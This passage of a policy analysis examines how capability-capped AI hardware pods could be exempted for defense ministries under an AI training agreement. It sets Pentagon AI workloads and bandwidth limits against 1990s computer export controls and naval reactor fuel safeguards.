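New START did not specify how long reversing a conversion had to take for a bomber or submarine tube to count as "incapable." An AI agreement could avoid disputes over this by requiring that removing a hardware limit take at least a stated number of days, and by having both sides measure that time before they accept the design.

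The number should depend on how much warning other governments need. Suppose removing the cap takes *R* days and the forbidden training run then takes *t* days. If inspectors notice as soon as the work begins, governments have

*W* = *R* + *t*

days before the finished model exists. Eight pods of 128 H100s, running at Meta's speed, would need about 28 days to perform 10^24 operations. If governments wanted 60 days of warning, removal would have to take at least 32 days. With 128 pods the run would take less than two days, so removal would have to take more than 58. A larger fleet therefore needs a cap that is slower to remove.

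The requirement is different if the owner cheats in secret, removing the cap after one visit and restoring it before the next. If restoring the cap takes as long as removing it, the owner needs 2*R* + *t* days between visits. With visits every 30 days and a removal time of 14 days, two days would remain for training, just enough for the 128 pods. A removal time of 15 days would leave none. Seals that show tampering would ease this requirement, because inspectors could find the evidence even after the owner had restored the cap.

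The labor needed to modify servers is a poor basis for estimating a minimum time, because thousands of people can work on them at once. Work on a submarine, by contrast, requires a berth and a specialized crew. At an hour per module, a thousand technicians could modify 10,000 modules in ten working hours. The owner could also start with only the few pods needed for one run.

The minimum time needed to remove the cap would be more reliable if it depended on scarce parts. If removal required new circuit boards that took three months to manufacture, extra technicians could not shorten the wait, but a hidden stock of boards could. Inspectors would therefore have to track how many boards, as well as chips, the manufacturer makes.

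At an exhibition like those under New START, the two sides could measure how long it takes to remove a cap. The ministry would show a capped server beside an uncapped one, and a team chosen by its rival would try to remove the cap as quickly as possible. They would need to repeat the test regularly. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

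The agreement should also specify in advance who can reject a design. Under New START, Russia could complain about a conversion but could not stop the United States from using it. If both sides had to approve each type of capped pod before the ministry installed it, a dispute would delay a purchase instead of casting doubt on hardware already in service.

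## Running military and intelligence AI on capped pods

A cap that inspectors can verify is of little use if the ministry's AI no longer works under it. Most public figures on military use of AI come from the United States, where it has grown quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models. By September 2026, 1.7 million people had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Officials plan to put the same kind of models on secret and top secret networks.

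Palantir's Maven Smart System combines sensor data and intelligence to help commanders choose targets. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that an official credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran.

### How a 1990s study matched missions to computing power

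In the 1990s the US government wanted to let companies export computers without giving rivals machines that could design weapons or break codes. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study that the Commerce Department helped fund, worked out where the export limit should be.

Goodman and colleagues asked people who ran military computing programs for the smallest computer that could do each job, then looked up its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The answer often depended on a deadline, since a computer that takes a week to break a code is no use to someone who needs the message within 24 hours. They also used a Pentagon database of about 700 applications. In it they found a group of research and development jobs starting at roughly 7,000 Mtops, and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defense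 against anti-ship missiles, at 10,000.

They then estimated the speed of the most powerful computer that governments could not realistically keep from spreading, based on factors such as how many units the manufacturer had sold, who sold them and how easily an owner could upgrade one. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before 2000. A workable export limit had to be above this figure and below what the important missions needed, so the range of workable limits was already narrow and shrinking.

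*Building on the Basics* (1995) provided much of the basis for the policy changes President Clinton announced that October. According to a 1998 summary by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the paper found that controls below 7,000 Mtops would cost too much and damage the credibility of the whole system.

Ordinary processors caused most of the trouble. A Silicon Graphics computer with two processors cost $128,000, and its owner could later add boards to reach 18 processors. Owners could connect workstations with standard network cables and free software. Goodman and colleagues considered most of these clusters impossible to control because every part was on general sale. But the links between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer, so clusters did well at jobs that split into independent pieces but badly at jobs like weather prediction. For this reason,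 they did not base the limit on clusters.

A few years later, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* found the controls still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to name an application that was extremely important, likely to interest a rival, and impossible to run without a computer that governments could control. CRS's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defines a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available ones.

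The old limit counted processing power and largely ignored the links between computers. A bandwidth cap has the advantage of restricting the speed of those links, which is what held back the clusters of 1995. But low-communication training reduces AI's need for fast links, as splitting a job into independent pieces did for those clusters. Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to recalculate the limits at least once a year, and officials would need to review a cap on defense computing just as often.

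### What each kind of AI work needs

The same method can test a capped pod, but here the aim is to leave enough capacity for the missions. The table gives rough minimums for a pod of up to 128 H100s. Researchers have proposed outside links of 0.125 and 1 megabyte per second.

| Work | Hardware | Data through the outside link | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for analysts, 1 trillion parameters | 16 to 128 H100s | Up to 0.2 MB/s out and 0.9 MB/s in | Yes, at 1 MB/s |
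| 950 software agents at once | 128 H100s | 0.1 MB/s out, more in | Yes, if their tools are inside the pod |
| Language model with 6 trillion parameters | At least 75 H100s | Similar to the smaller model | Yes, but inefficiently |
| Satellite images of 100,000 km² a day | Less than one H100 | 13 MB/s in | Only with a faster inbound link |
| Raw radio signals, 100 MHz wide | Depends on the task | 400 MB/s in | No, unless filtered first |
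| Vehicles and forward bases | 1 to 16 H100s | Almost none | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on classified data | 128 H100s | Almost none | Yes, but large jobs are slow |
| New model, 10 billion parameters | 128 H100s | None | Yes, in about two weeks |
| New frontier model, 10^26 operations | 128 H100s | None | No |
| Physics simulation | Thousands of accelerators | Gigabytes for every step | No |

### A trillion-parameter model on one pod

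The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. An American agency would want a non-Chinese model, but one of this size and design would need the same hardware.

At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A pod of 128 H100s could hold two copies, one on 32 chips for reading what users send and one on 96 chips for writing answers. The 96 chips have 7,680 gigabytes of memory, so 6,680 remain after loading the model.

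That remainder determines how many people the pod can serve. In a model of this design, the chips have to store about 70 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token in a conversation. A conversation of 20,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long report with questions about it, takes 1.4 gigabytes, so the pod has room for about 4,700 conversations at once.

If each of the 96 chips generates 1,000 tokens per second, a tenth of what Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated for newer hardware, every conversation gets about 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. An analyst who spends a tenth of the working day waiting for answers needs one of these conversations only a tenth of the time, so one pod could serve about 47,000 such analysts.

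Eleven pods could serve the Pentagon's 500,000 heavy users even if they were all at work at once. The pods would contain about 1,400 H100s, worth $42 million at $30,000 each.

Actual use seems to be lighter. The Pentagon reports tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil in its first six months. Even 90 million would average about 25 per second during working hours. Answering them at 1,000 tokens each would use about a quarter of one pod's writing capacity, though agents that take many steps per prompt would need much more.

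The link is a tighter constraint. At 18 bits per token, a pod writing 96,000 tokens per second would send about 1.73 megabits per second, well over the one-megabit cap. But many current models reason at length before they answer, and the reasoning can stay inside the pod. If only a quarter of the tokens were part of the answers, the pod would need to send only about 0.43 megabits per second.

Incoming documents need more bandwidth. If analysts sent four tokens for every one the model wrote, the pod would receive about 860 kilobytes per second. A link of one megabyte per second could carry that, but a link of one megabit per second could carry only a seventh of it without better compression. The ministry could avoid much of this traffic by keeping its document library on disks inside the pod, so that analysts only had to send their questions.

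### Smaller pods and larger models

An agreement with a limit of 10^24 operations would require much smaller pods. The table shows how many 20,000-token conversations or 100,000-token agents would fit in the memory left after loading Kimi K2.

| Pod | Memory left | Conversations at once | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s, counting the writing chips | 6,680 GB | 4,700 | 950 |
| 40 H100s | 2,200 GB | 1,500 | 310 |
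| 16 H100s | 280 GB | 200 | 40 |
| 4 Rubins | 152 GB | 100 | 20 |

Both the 40 H100s and the four Rubins would stay at or near the limit after a year of training with 8-bit numbers. With H100s, the ministry could serve the same half-million users with 34 pods of 40 as with 11 pods of 128, using about the same number of chips. With Rubins, it would need about 500 pods of four, because the model takes up almost all of each pod's memory.

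Small pods would also suit the way classified work is organized. Secret and top secret networks have to stay separate, as do many individual programs, so the ministry needs separate machines for them anyway.

Very large models are harder to serve on capped pods. A six-trillion-parameter model, the size that Lucid Computing estimated for Anthropic's Fable, takes up 6,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It would fit on a capped pod of 128 H100s, leaving 4,240 gigabytes for conversations. If each conversation took four gigabytes, the pod could serve about 1,060 at once, or eight per chip. A group of 320 H100s, the size DeepSeek used to serve its own model, could serve 4,900, or 15 per chip. Capped pods would therefore need almost twice as many chips in total to serve the same number of conversations.

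Chips in larger groups also spend less time per token fetching parameters from memory. A chip has to fetch the parameters of one of the model's experts before it can use that expert. In a larger group, each chip holds fewer experts and receives more tokens for each one, so each fetch serves more tokens.

Splitting one copy of the model across two capped pods would be as impractical as pipeline training between pods. If the model were as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, a link of one megabyte per second could carry only 30 tokens per second across all users, and a link of one megabit per second could carry only four. The whole model therefore has to fit inside a single pod. 40 H100s could hold it only if each parameter were reduced to four bits, which would leave room for about 50 conversations.

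Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wants to avoid larger models where a smaller one will do. Harper quotes him as saying that the department lacks computing capacity and should match model size to the task.

### Software and cyber agents

Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps, within five weeks of getting a tool for building them. They ran 1.1 million sessions in those weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is about 44,000 sessions per working day. If each lasted ten minutes, about 920 would be running at any moment in an eight-hour day, which is about the most one pod of 128 H100s could handle.

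Agents that work around the clock need far more compute. To run 100,000 of them at the same time, a ministry would need about 105 pods with 13,500 H100s in total. The slow links between pods would hardly matter for coordination, because the agents can work together by sending text.

The location of the agents' tools matters more. At 50 tokens per second each, 950 agents write about 107 kilobytes per second, which just fits through a one-megabit link. But a software agent may read ten times as much as it writes, because it opens files and runs tests. At that rate, if the files were outside the pod, incoming traffic would exceed even one megabyte per second. The ministry should therefore put the ordinary servers that store and run the software inside the pod.

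A cyber unit's targets are outside the pod, but its agents could send short commands to computers elsewhere, which would do the scanning and send back summaries. Moving captured data into the pod is harder. A 100-gigabyte copy of an enemy computer's disk would take 28 hours to arrive at one megabyte per second and more than nine days at one megabit per second. A courier carrying a disk would be quicker, but inspectors would then have to control what went in and out on disks.

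### Imagery, video and radio signals

Sensor data is the clearest mismatch with a slow link. A satellite image with pixels 30 centimeters wide has about 11 million pixels per square kilometer. Imaging 100,000 square kilometers a day at one byte per pixel produces 1.1 terabytes, an average of 13 megabytes per second. That is 13 times the looser cap and 100 times the stricter one.

A one-megabyte-per-second link can carry only one stream of high-definition drone video, which takes about 0.6 megabytes per second after compression. It cannot carry the raw output of a receiver that records a band of radio frequencies 100 megahertz wide. Such a receiver takes 100 million samples per second and, at four bytes per sample, produces 400 megabytes per second.

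Image recognition takes very little computing by comparison. If a recognition model needs a trillion operations for every million pixels, the satellite images above would use about 1% of one H100. The ministry could therefore run that model on a small machine outside the pod, well below the draft agreement's registration threshold. The machine would find vehicles or ships and send only small cut-out pictures of them to the larger model. If each picture is three kilobytes, a one-megabit-per-second link could carry 3.6 million a day. Radio signals could go through a similar filter that forwards only the conversations or radar pulses of interest.

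A drawback of filtering is that the large model never receives the material the small one discards. An analyst who wanted to re-examine a month of images with a better model would have to bring them all into the pod.

A fast link in one direction would solve this. The results of image analysis are mostly coordinates and short descriptions. During the Iran campaign, US forces struck about 340 targets a day. Sending out a thousand one-kilobyte reports for each target would have required four kilobytes per second. At that speed, the 18-gigabyte compressed update for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take 52 days to leave the pod.

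Secure sites already use one-way links, which have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Inspectors could check that these links have no return fiber. An imagery pod with a fast one-way link in and a very slow link out looks practical, and it would restrict joint training more tightly than a link of one megabyte per second in both directions.

### Vehicles and forward bases

A drone or armored vehicle typically carries one or two small accelerators and has to work when the enemy jams its radio. Its model may have only a few billion parameters. Its accelerators don't need fast links to those in other vehicles, so a cap would not hinder the user.

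The Pentagon also wants computing in containers near the front, according to James Mazol, a senior research official whom Harper quotes. A container with 16 H100s could run Kimi K2 for about 200 people at once. It would use roughly 21 kilowatts, which a generator can supply, and it could keep working with no outside connection.

Such a container would be just small enough to avoid registration under the draft agreement. This would suit an army that doesn't want foreign inspectors at a forward base. But if the army parked 100 containers at a depot and connected them with fast cables, their 1,600 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 18 days.

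Suppliers may limit this use more than the hardware does. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits use only through the cloud and rules out deployment on devices in the field, partly to keep its models out of autonomous weapons. A force that wanted to run a large model in a container would need a different supplier or an open-weight model.

### Fine-tuning and training on classified data

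Harper also quotes Mazol as saying that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers. It therefore has to do this work on its own machines, which would be capped.

One pod has enough compute for ordinary fine-tuning. Training Kimi K2 on a billion tokens of classified reports would take about 2 × 10^20 operations, or roughly an hour on the pod's 128 H100s at 40% utilization. Memory is the tighter constraint, because standard training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for this model, and the pod has only 10. The ministry could instead use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and send only those to other pods. At two gigabytes, they would take about half an hour to send at one megabyte per second, or four and a half hours at one megabit per second.

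Larger jobs would be slow. In the opinion piece *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (QOSHE, 2026), Space Force major Katherine Carroll argues that the ability to retrain models quickly could determine how fast a military adapts in war, and that updating a modern model often takes thousands of GPUs. A job that occupied 2,000 H100s for two days would take one capped pod a month, and by then the enemy might have changed its radar or camouflage again.

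It is unclear how often this would happen. Carroll gives no example of a model that needed thousands of chips for retraining. Recognition models for radar or images are usually far smaller than language models, and a ministry could retrain many of them at once, one in each pod. The cap would constrain the ministry most if it had to retrain one very large model quickly.

One pod could train a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens in two weeks, which would be enough for many specialized uses. It could not train a frontier model, because the cap is meant to prevent that.

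### Physics simulation

The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons, so its nuclear laboratories use similar accelerators to simulate them and judge whether old warheads still work. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has more than 40,000 accelerators, each about as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization they could perform 10^24 operations in less than 18 hours.

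A simulation divides an object into a grid of small cells and calculates the pressure, temperature and other quantities in each one. It then moves forward one tiny time step and repeats the calculation. Each cell depends on its neighbors, so chips that hold adjacent parts of the grid have to exchange their boundary values at every step.

Suppose each chip holds a cube 512 cells on a side, and a pod of 128 chips holds a block of 2,048 by 2,048 by 4,096 cells. The block's surface has about 42 million cells. With ten 8-byte quantities per cell, the pod has to send 3.4 gigabytes per step. If the chips take a tenth of a second to calculate a step, a one-megabyte-per-second link would need almost an hour to send this data, so the simulation would run more than 30,000 times slower.

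Low-communication methods like DiLoCo cannot fix this, because a shock wave crossing from one part of the grid to another has to arrive at the right moment.

Limiting the type of arithmetic chips can do would slow AI training considerably, but it would not rule out a training run of 10^24 operations. Weapons simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, while AI training uses 16 bits or fewer, so a manufacturer could make chips without the circuits for fast low-precision arithmetic. But 40,000 such chips, each performing 60 trillion 64-bit operations per second, could still finish that run in about 12 days at 40% utilization.

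Simulation computers would therefore need separate rules. There are few of these machines, so an agreement could list them individually. The United States and Japan did this from 1984 to 1991, when they jointly controlled exports of about ten named supercomputers. According to Goodman and colleagues, the safeguards for exported machines could include 24-hour surveillance, software that audited the computer's activity logs, and limits on who could use it. A weapons laboratory would find all of these much harder to accept than a slow cable. The agreement could instead let the laboratory keep a few uncapped machines and count their full training capacity against the country's total allowance.

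### Why a defense ministry might accept or refuse

The strongest reason to accept capped pods is that the Pentagon already gets its best models from outside. A ministry that buys finished models loses little if its own hardware cannot produce them. Until 2025, about 80,000 Pentagon staff used generative AI, mostly through models that military laboratories had put together. GenAI.mil now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the department made agreements with several technology companies to put their models on classified networks.

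Missing features, rather than slow links, may be what holds users back. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home was worth four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of features such as access to email and programming interfaces, not a lack of chips.

Capped pods are scattered clusters by design, but the Pentagon plans to centralize its AI computing. It requested $29.5 billion for 2027 for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in secure data centers, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* gives a total of $46 billion over several years. The budget documents describe a move away from "scattered clusters" of GPUs toward a centralized system, according to DefenseScoop's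 *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

The funding is uncertain. The administration built parts of its 2027 plan on a special spending bill with about $350 billion for defense, but senior Republicans had cast doubt on that bill by July, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* by Lackey (2026), whose company sells planning software to the military. Even if the bill fails, the request is good evidence of what the department wants.

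Dependence on suppliers is the more serious objection. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, labeled the company a supply chain risk and began replacing its models on classified systems. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the replacement was about 90% complete and that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

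Under its own contract, OpenAI also runs the safety software around its models and can end the agreement if the government breaks the terms. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, cannot use the service without a new agreement. A ministry that could train its own models would negotiate from a stronger position.

Open-weight models reduce this dependence, because nobody can withdraw a model that is already running in the ministry's pod. They would not help if developers stopped publishing them, or if the best ones came from a rival country.

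The remaining fear is that the other side will cheat. Asked about calls to slow AI development, the Pentagon's top AI officer said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). His office has since become the Super Intelligence Office (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*), which does not suggest much appetite for limits on training.

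An agreement with inspections on both sides would bind the rival too. But if the rival secretly trained a better model, the ministry could not train a comparable one on its own hardware, and domestic developers would be under the same limit. The government would have to leave the agreement and restart training, most likely in commercial data centers, which hold far more accelerators than the military does.

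Carroll nevertheless proposes that the military borrow GPUs in those commercial data centers for classified work in an emergency, much as it can call on civilian airliners. Under an AI agreement, this would move chips from inspected to exempted status just when other governments were most worried about them.

The same conflict affects how long a cap should take to remove. If removal takes 60 days, other governments get two months of warning, but the ministry must wait just as long before it can use its own pods against a rival that may have started training long ago.

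## Naval reactor fuel exempted from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards have included an exemption for military users since the early 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material. But the treaty does not forbid them from having nuclear-powered submarines. Some navies use reactor fuel enriched enough for a bomb, and a navy is unlikely to let inspectors monitor its fuel at sea.

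### What a state declares and what it may keep secret

The IAEA put the exemption in paragraph 14 of its standard safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153. A state may withdraw nuclear material for a "non-proscribed military activity", which covers submarine reactors but not nuclear explosives. In return, the state has to:

- tell the agency about the activity and confirm that the material is not covered by an earlier promise of purely peaceful use;
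- promise not to use the material in nuclear weapons while the exemption lasts;
- agree with the agency, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will stop;
- keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempted material, and of any exports;
- return the material to safeguards as soon as it goes back to peaceful use.

The agency's consent covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It cannot approve or reject the military activity and has no right to classified information about it. A government does not have to explain why it needs a submarine, how the reactor works or where the boat is.

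Ordinary safeguards rely mainly on accounting. Inspectors measure the material that enters and leaves a defined area, compare the records with the material present, and use seals and cameras as further checks. Under paragraph 14, the state reports how much material is exempt, but the agency cannot apply its normal checks to the fuel in the submarine.

No state has yet used the exemption, so nobody knows how well it works. InDepthNews reports that the agency has kept the drafting committee's records closed for more than fifty years. This makes it harder to determine what the drafters intended.

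### Australia's welded reactors

Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Australia describes a plan for Australia to receive complete submarines first and later build its own around complete, welded power units from abroad, with the first Australian-built boat expected in the early 2040s.

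The fuel would be weapons-grade uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Enrichment raises that share, and weapons typically use about 90%. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and outside experts estimate that a submarine core contains hundreds of kilograms.

The three governments announced several restrictions in March 2023. The power units would need no refueling during their lifetime. Australia would not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel to chemically separate the reusable material. The fuel could not be used in a weapon without chemical processing, and Australia promised not to seek the facilities to do that processing.

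To misuse the fuel, Australia would therefore have to cut open a power unit, remove the fuel and process it in a secret plant. If the reactor had already run, the fuel would be intensely radioactive. The navy would also lose the use of the submarine.

The agency can search for such a plant even if it cannot inspect the inside of the reactor. It already visits sites in Australia, collects environmental samples and studies satellite images of declared locations. These checks matter as much as the weld because the fuel would need no further enrichment.

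Australia has not yet agreed an exemption with the agency. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, the AUKUS agreement on naval propulsion took effect in January 2025 and allows transfers of nuclear material and equipment only once an arrangement is in place. Australia and the agency met again in Australia in March 2026, and the mission reported in June that talks were continuing. The talks have covered how the agency could verify the fuel before the exemption begins, how long the exemption would last and when safeguards would resume.

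Critics consider the arrangement dangerous. In a summary of their arguments that the IAEA circulated in 2025, they object to a large transfer of weapons-grade uranium outside safeguards to a country without nuclear weapons. The Australian Permanent Mission replied in 2026 that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion, and that the agency could still meet its technical objectives throughout the submarines' lives. Whether it could is hard to judge before anyone has seen the arrangement.

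### Brazil's homemade fuel

Brazil plans to build both the reactor and the fuel itself, so there will be no foreign supplier to weld the unit shut. The Brazilian Navy describes a domestic supply chain that runs from uranium mining through enrichment and fuel assembly to a prototype reactor on land. Brazil told the 2026 NPT review conference that the submarine would use low-enriched uranium (less than 20% uranium-235) and that the submarine "does not pose proliferation risk."

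Uranium is harder to account for in Brazil than in Australia. Each of Australia's welded power units is a single object, while Brazil's uranium passes through several plants as gas, powder and solid fuel, and inspectors have to measure it repeatedly. All the plants that will produce the fuel are under safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Brazil.

Brazil's exemption is also worded differently from Australia's. Article 13 of Brazil's safeguards agreement with Argentina, their joint inspection agency and the IAEA provides for "special procedures" while the fuel is in a submarine or prototype, whereas Australia's agreement provides for safeguards to stop. A Brazilian working paper published by the United Nations describes these as procedures for applying safeguards, which suggests that some checks would continue.

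Brazil proposed procedures in May 2022, and the IAEA presented its own ideas later that year. Inspectors have since checked the prototype reactor's design during construction. In September 2024 they tested a procedure for doing these checks without exposing sensitive information. The agency also held a workshop to help Brazilian designers plan for inspections before the buildings were finished.

The special procedures were still under negotiation in 2026. There is time to finish them because the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*).

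### Low-enriched fuel as a capability cap

Limiting naval fuel to less than 20% uranium-235 would work like a capability cap. The navy could keep its reactor and missions secret, but nobody could make a practical bomb from the fuel without enriching it further.

The protection depends on how enriched the uranium already is. The table shows what an owner would need in order to obtain 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment. It uses the standard formula for enrichment work and assumes that the plant's waste uranium contains 0.3% uranium-235.

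| Starting material | Uranium needed | Enrichment work remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 6,100 kg | 100% |
| Low-enriched fuel, 5% | 530 kg | 29% |
| Low-enriched fuel, just under 20% | 126 kg | 10% |
| Weapons-grade fuel, 90% | 28 kg | None |

Fuel enriched to just under the limit is therefore already much of the way to weapons material. It is fairly safe in a country without an enrichment plant, but if the country has one, inspectors also have to watch the plant. Brazil's fuel would be safer than Australia's, but Brazil would have the means to enrich it further, whereas Australia would have no means to process its fuel.

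AI training has a similar problem, because an owner can save a partly trained model and finish it on other machines. If capped hardware could complete 90% of a forbidden training run, a small hidden cluster could do the rest. A limit on pods would have to be set well below the forbidden amount, just as fuel enriched to 5% gives more protection than fuel enriched to 19%.

South Korea may become the clearest test of this cap. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that the country has US consent to build submarines that use fuel enriched below 20%. It has no enrichment plant. In September 2026 it formally notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin talks on an exemption, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). But in November it had still not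 secured the fuel from the United States, according to Bahk's *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026).

### What the US Navy would lose

The US Navy fuels its reactors with weapons-grade uranium and has long resisted switching to lower enrichment, mainly because its reactors would not last as long between refuelings. A given amount of uranium at 20% enrichment contains less than a quarter as much uranium-235 as the same amount at 93%, so the Navy would have to fit a larger core or refuel more often. The reactor in a Virginia-class attack submarine is designed to run for about 33 years without refueling.

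In its *Conceptual Research and Development Plan for Low-Enriched Uranium Naval Fuel* (2016), the Navy's reactor office estimated that developing a suitable fuel would take at least 15 years and $1 billion, with no guarantee of success. It thought the resulting reactors would be less capable, more expensive and unlikely to last as long as a submarine. In 2018 the secretaries of the Navy and energy advised Congress against the research, citing the fuel's effects on endurance, reactor size, ship costs and operations.

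Nonproliferation experts such as Frank von Hippel of Princeton University point to France, whose nuclear submarines already use low-enriched fuel. France refuels them about every ten years and builds them with hatches that make refueling easier. Von Hippel has also argued that if the US Navy switched to low-enriched fuel, the United States would not have to produce weapons-grade uranium again when its stock from old warheads runs out. Other countries will also find it easier to insist on weapons-grade fuel as long as the US Navy calls it necessary.

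France runs its nuclear submarines on low-enriched fuel, but its example does not refute the Navy's complaint about endurance. Cost seems a weaker objection, since a billion dollars over 15 years is about $67 million a year and a new attack submarine costs several billion.

A defense ministry would face much the same choice with capped pods. Its own missions would suffer from worse performance, while much of the benefit would go to other countries. The Navy's resistance suggests that even a technically workable cap may fail unless rivals accept the same limit, giving the ministry some benefit in return.

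### What an AI agreement could copy

The simplest lesson is to limit what the exempt user holds, so that the agreement does not depend entirely on promises about how the user will use it. Paragraph 14 contains no such limit. Brazil and South Korea plan to use low-enriched fuel, but another state could withdraw weapons-grade material from safeguards under the same rule. An AI agreement should write the limits on pod size and outside bandwidth into the exemption.

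Inspectors could examine the hardware before the supplier delivers it complete and sealed, like Australia's welded reactor units. But a pod would need repairs far more often than a reactor that never needs refueling, so the supplier might have to replace whole sealed units.

The agreement would also need a record of everything that entered and left. A ministry could report the number and type of its exempted chips, as a state under paragraph 14 reports the quantity and composition of its fuel. At the end of a pod's service life, the ministry would hand it over for inspection or destroy it in front of inspectors.

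Another provision in the IAEA's standard agreement counts nuclear material by what it can do. It lets a state exempt small amounts, up to a weighted total of one kilogram. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its mass multiplied by its enrichment, and uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as its mass multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. A state could therefore exempt 80 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5%, but only 1.1 kilograms enriched to 90%. A limit on a pod's total computing speed would count chips in the same way.

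The agreement should also settle most of these details before anyone claims the exemption. Australia began consulting the IAEA in 2021 and Brazil in 2022. Neither has a finished arrangement, and governments still disagree about who should approve one. The IAEA's director general has promised to send each arrangement to its board for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves unclear whether the board could reject one.

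Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that China wants the board and all member states to decide how the agency monitors South Korea's fuel, while the United States maintains that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2017) observed that nuclear powers' opposition to a new submarine program depends on which country is building it. A fixed rule would leave less room for treating countries differently.

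### Why uranium is easier to control

A kilogram of uranium at 20% enrichment is about as useful for a bomb today as it was decades ago, when the IAEA wrote paragraph 14. An inspector can weigh it and measure its composition. But each new generation of chips gives a pod of the same size more computing power, and better algorithms make even an unchanged pod more capable. A ministry's chips could therefore become more dangerous even if the record of them stayed accurate.

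Computing also leaves no trace in a chip that would show an inspector what the chip had been used for. Fuel taken out of a naval reactor is missing afterwards, and fuel that stays in place changes as it burns, so specialists can estimate how much energy it has produced. An accelerator that has spent six months on a forbidden training run can go straight back to permitted work, and someone may already have taken the trained model out of the building on a disk.

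More fundamentally, a state has to remove naval fuel from its reactor to put it in a bomb, but a ministry can misuse its accelerators without moving them. Counting what enters and leaves therefore protects much less in a data center than on a submarine. An AI agreement would have to limit what the chips could do together while they were inside the data center, and inspectors would have to keep checking that limit. Chips are at least easier to account for, since they can be counted exactly, while uranium measurements always have some error.

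The nuclear exemption has also never had to constrain the strongest military powers. The NPT recognizes the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to put their naval fuel under safeguards. An agreement on AI training would have to cover the armed forces of at least the United States and China, which have the most to hide and could hide it more easily because they have the most computing power.

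## Keeping uncapped chips out of the exempted pool

An owner could train a forbidden model at an exempted site without defeating any caps if the building also contained uncapped chips. At 40% of their rated speed, 2,000 uncapped H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days and 2.5 × 10^25 in a year. These chips would need fast links only to one another, so the owner could leave every throttle and seal on the declared pods intact.

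The hidden chips could also do the training part of reinforcement learning while the capped pods generate attempts. If generating attempts took nine-tenths of the computing, 2,000 uncapped chips could do the training for 18,000 capped ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. Capability caps help only with the first. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding undeclared chips to become unworkable before the other two, as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

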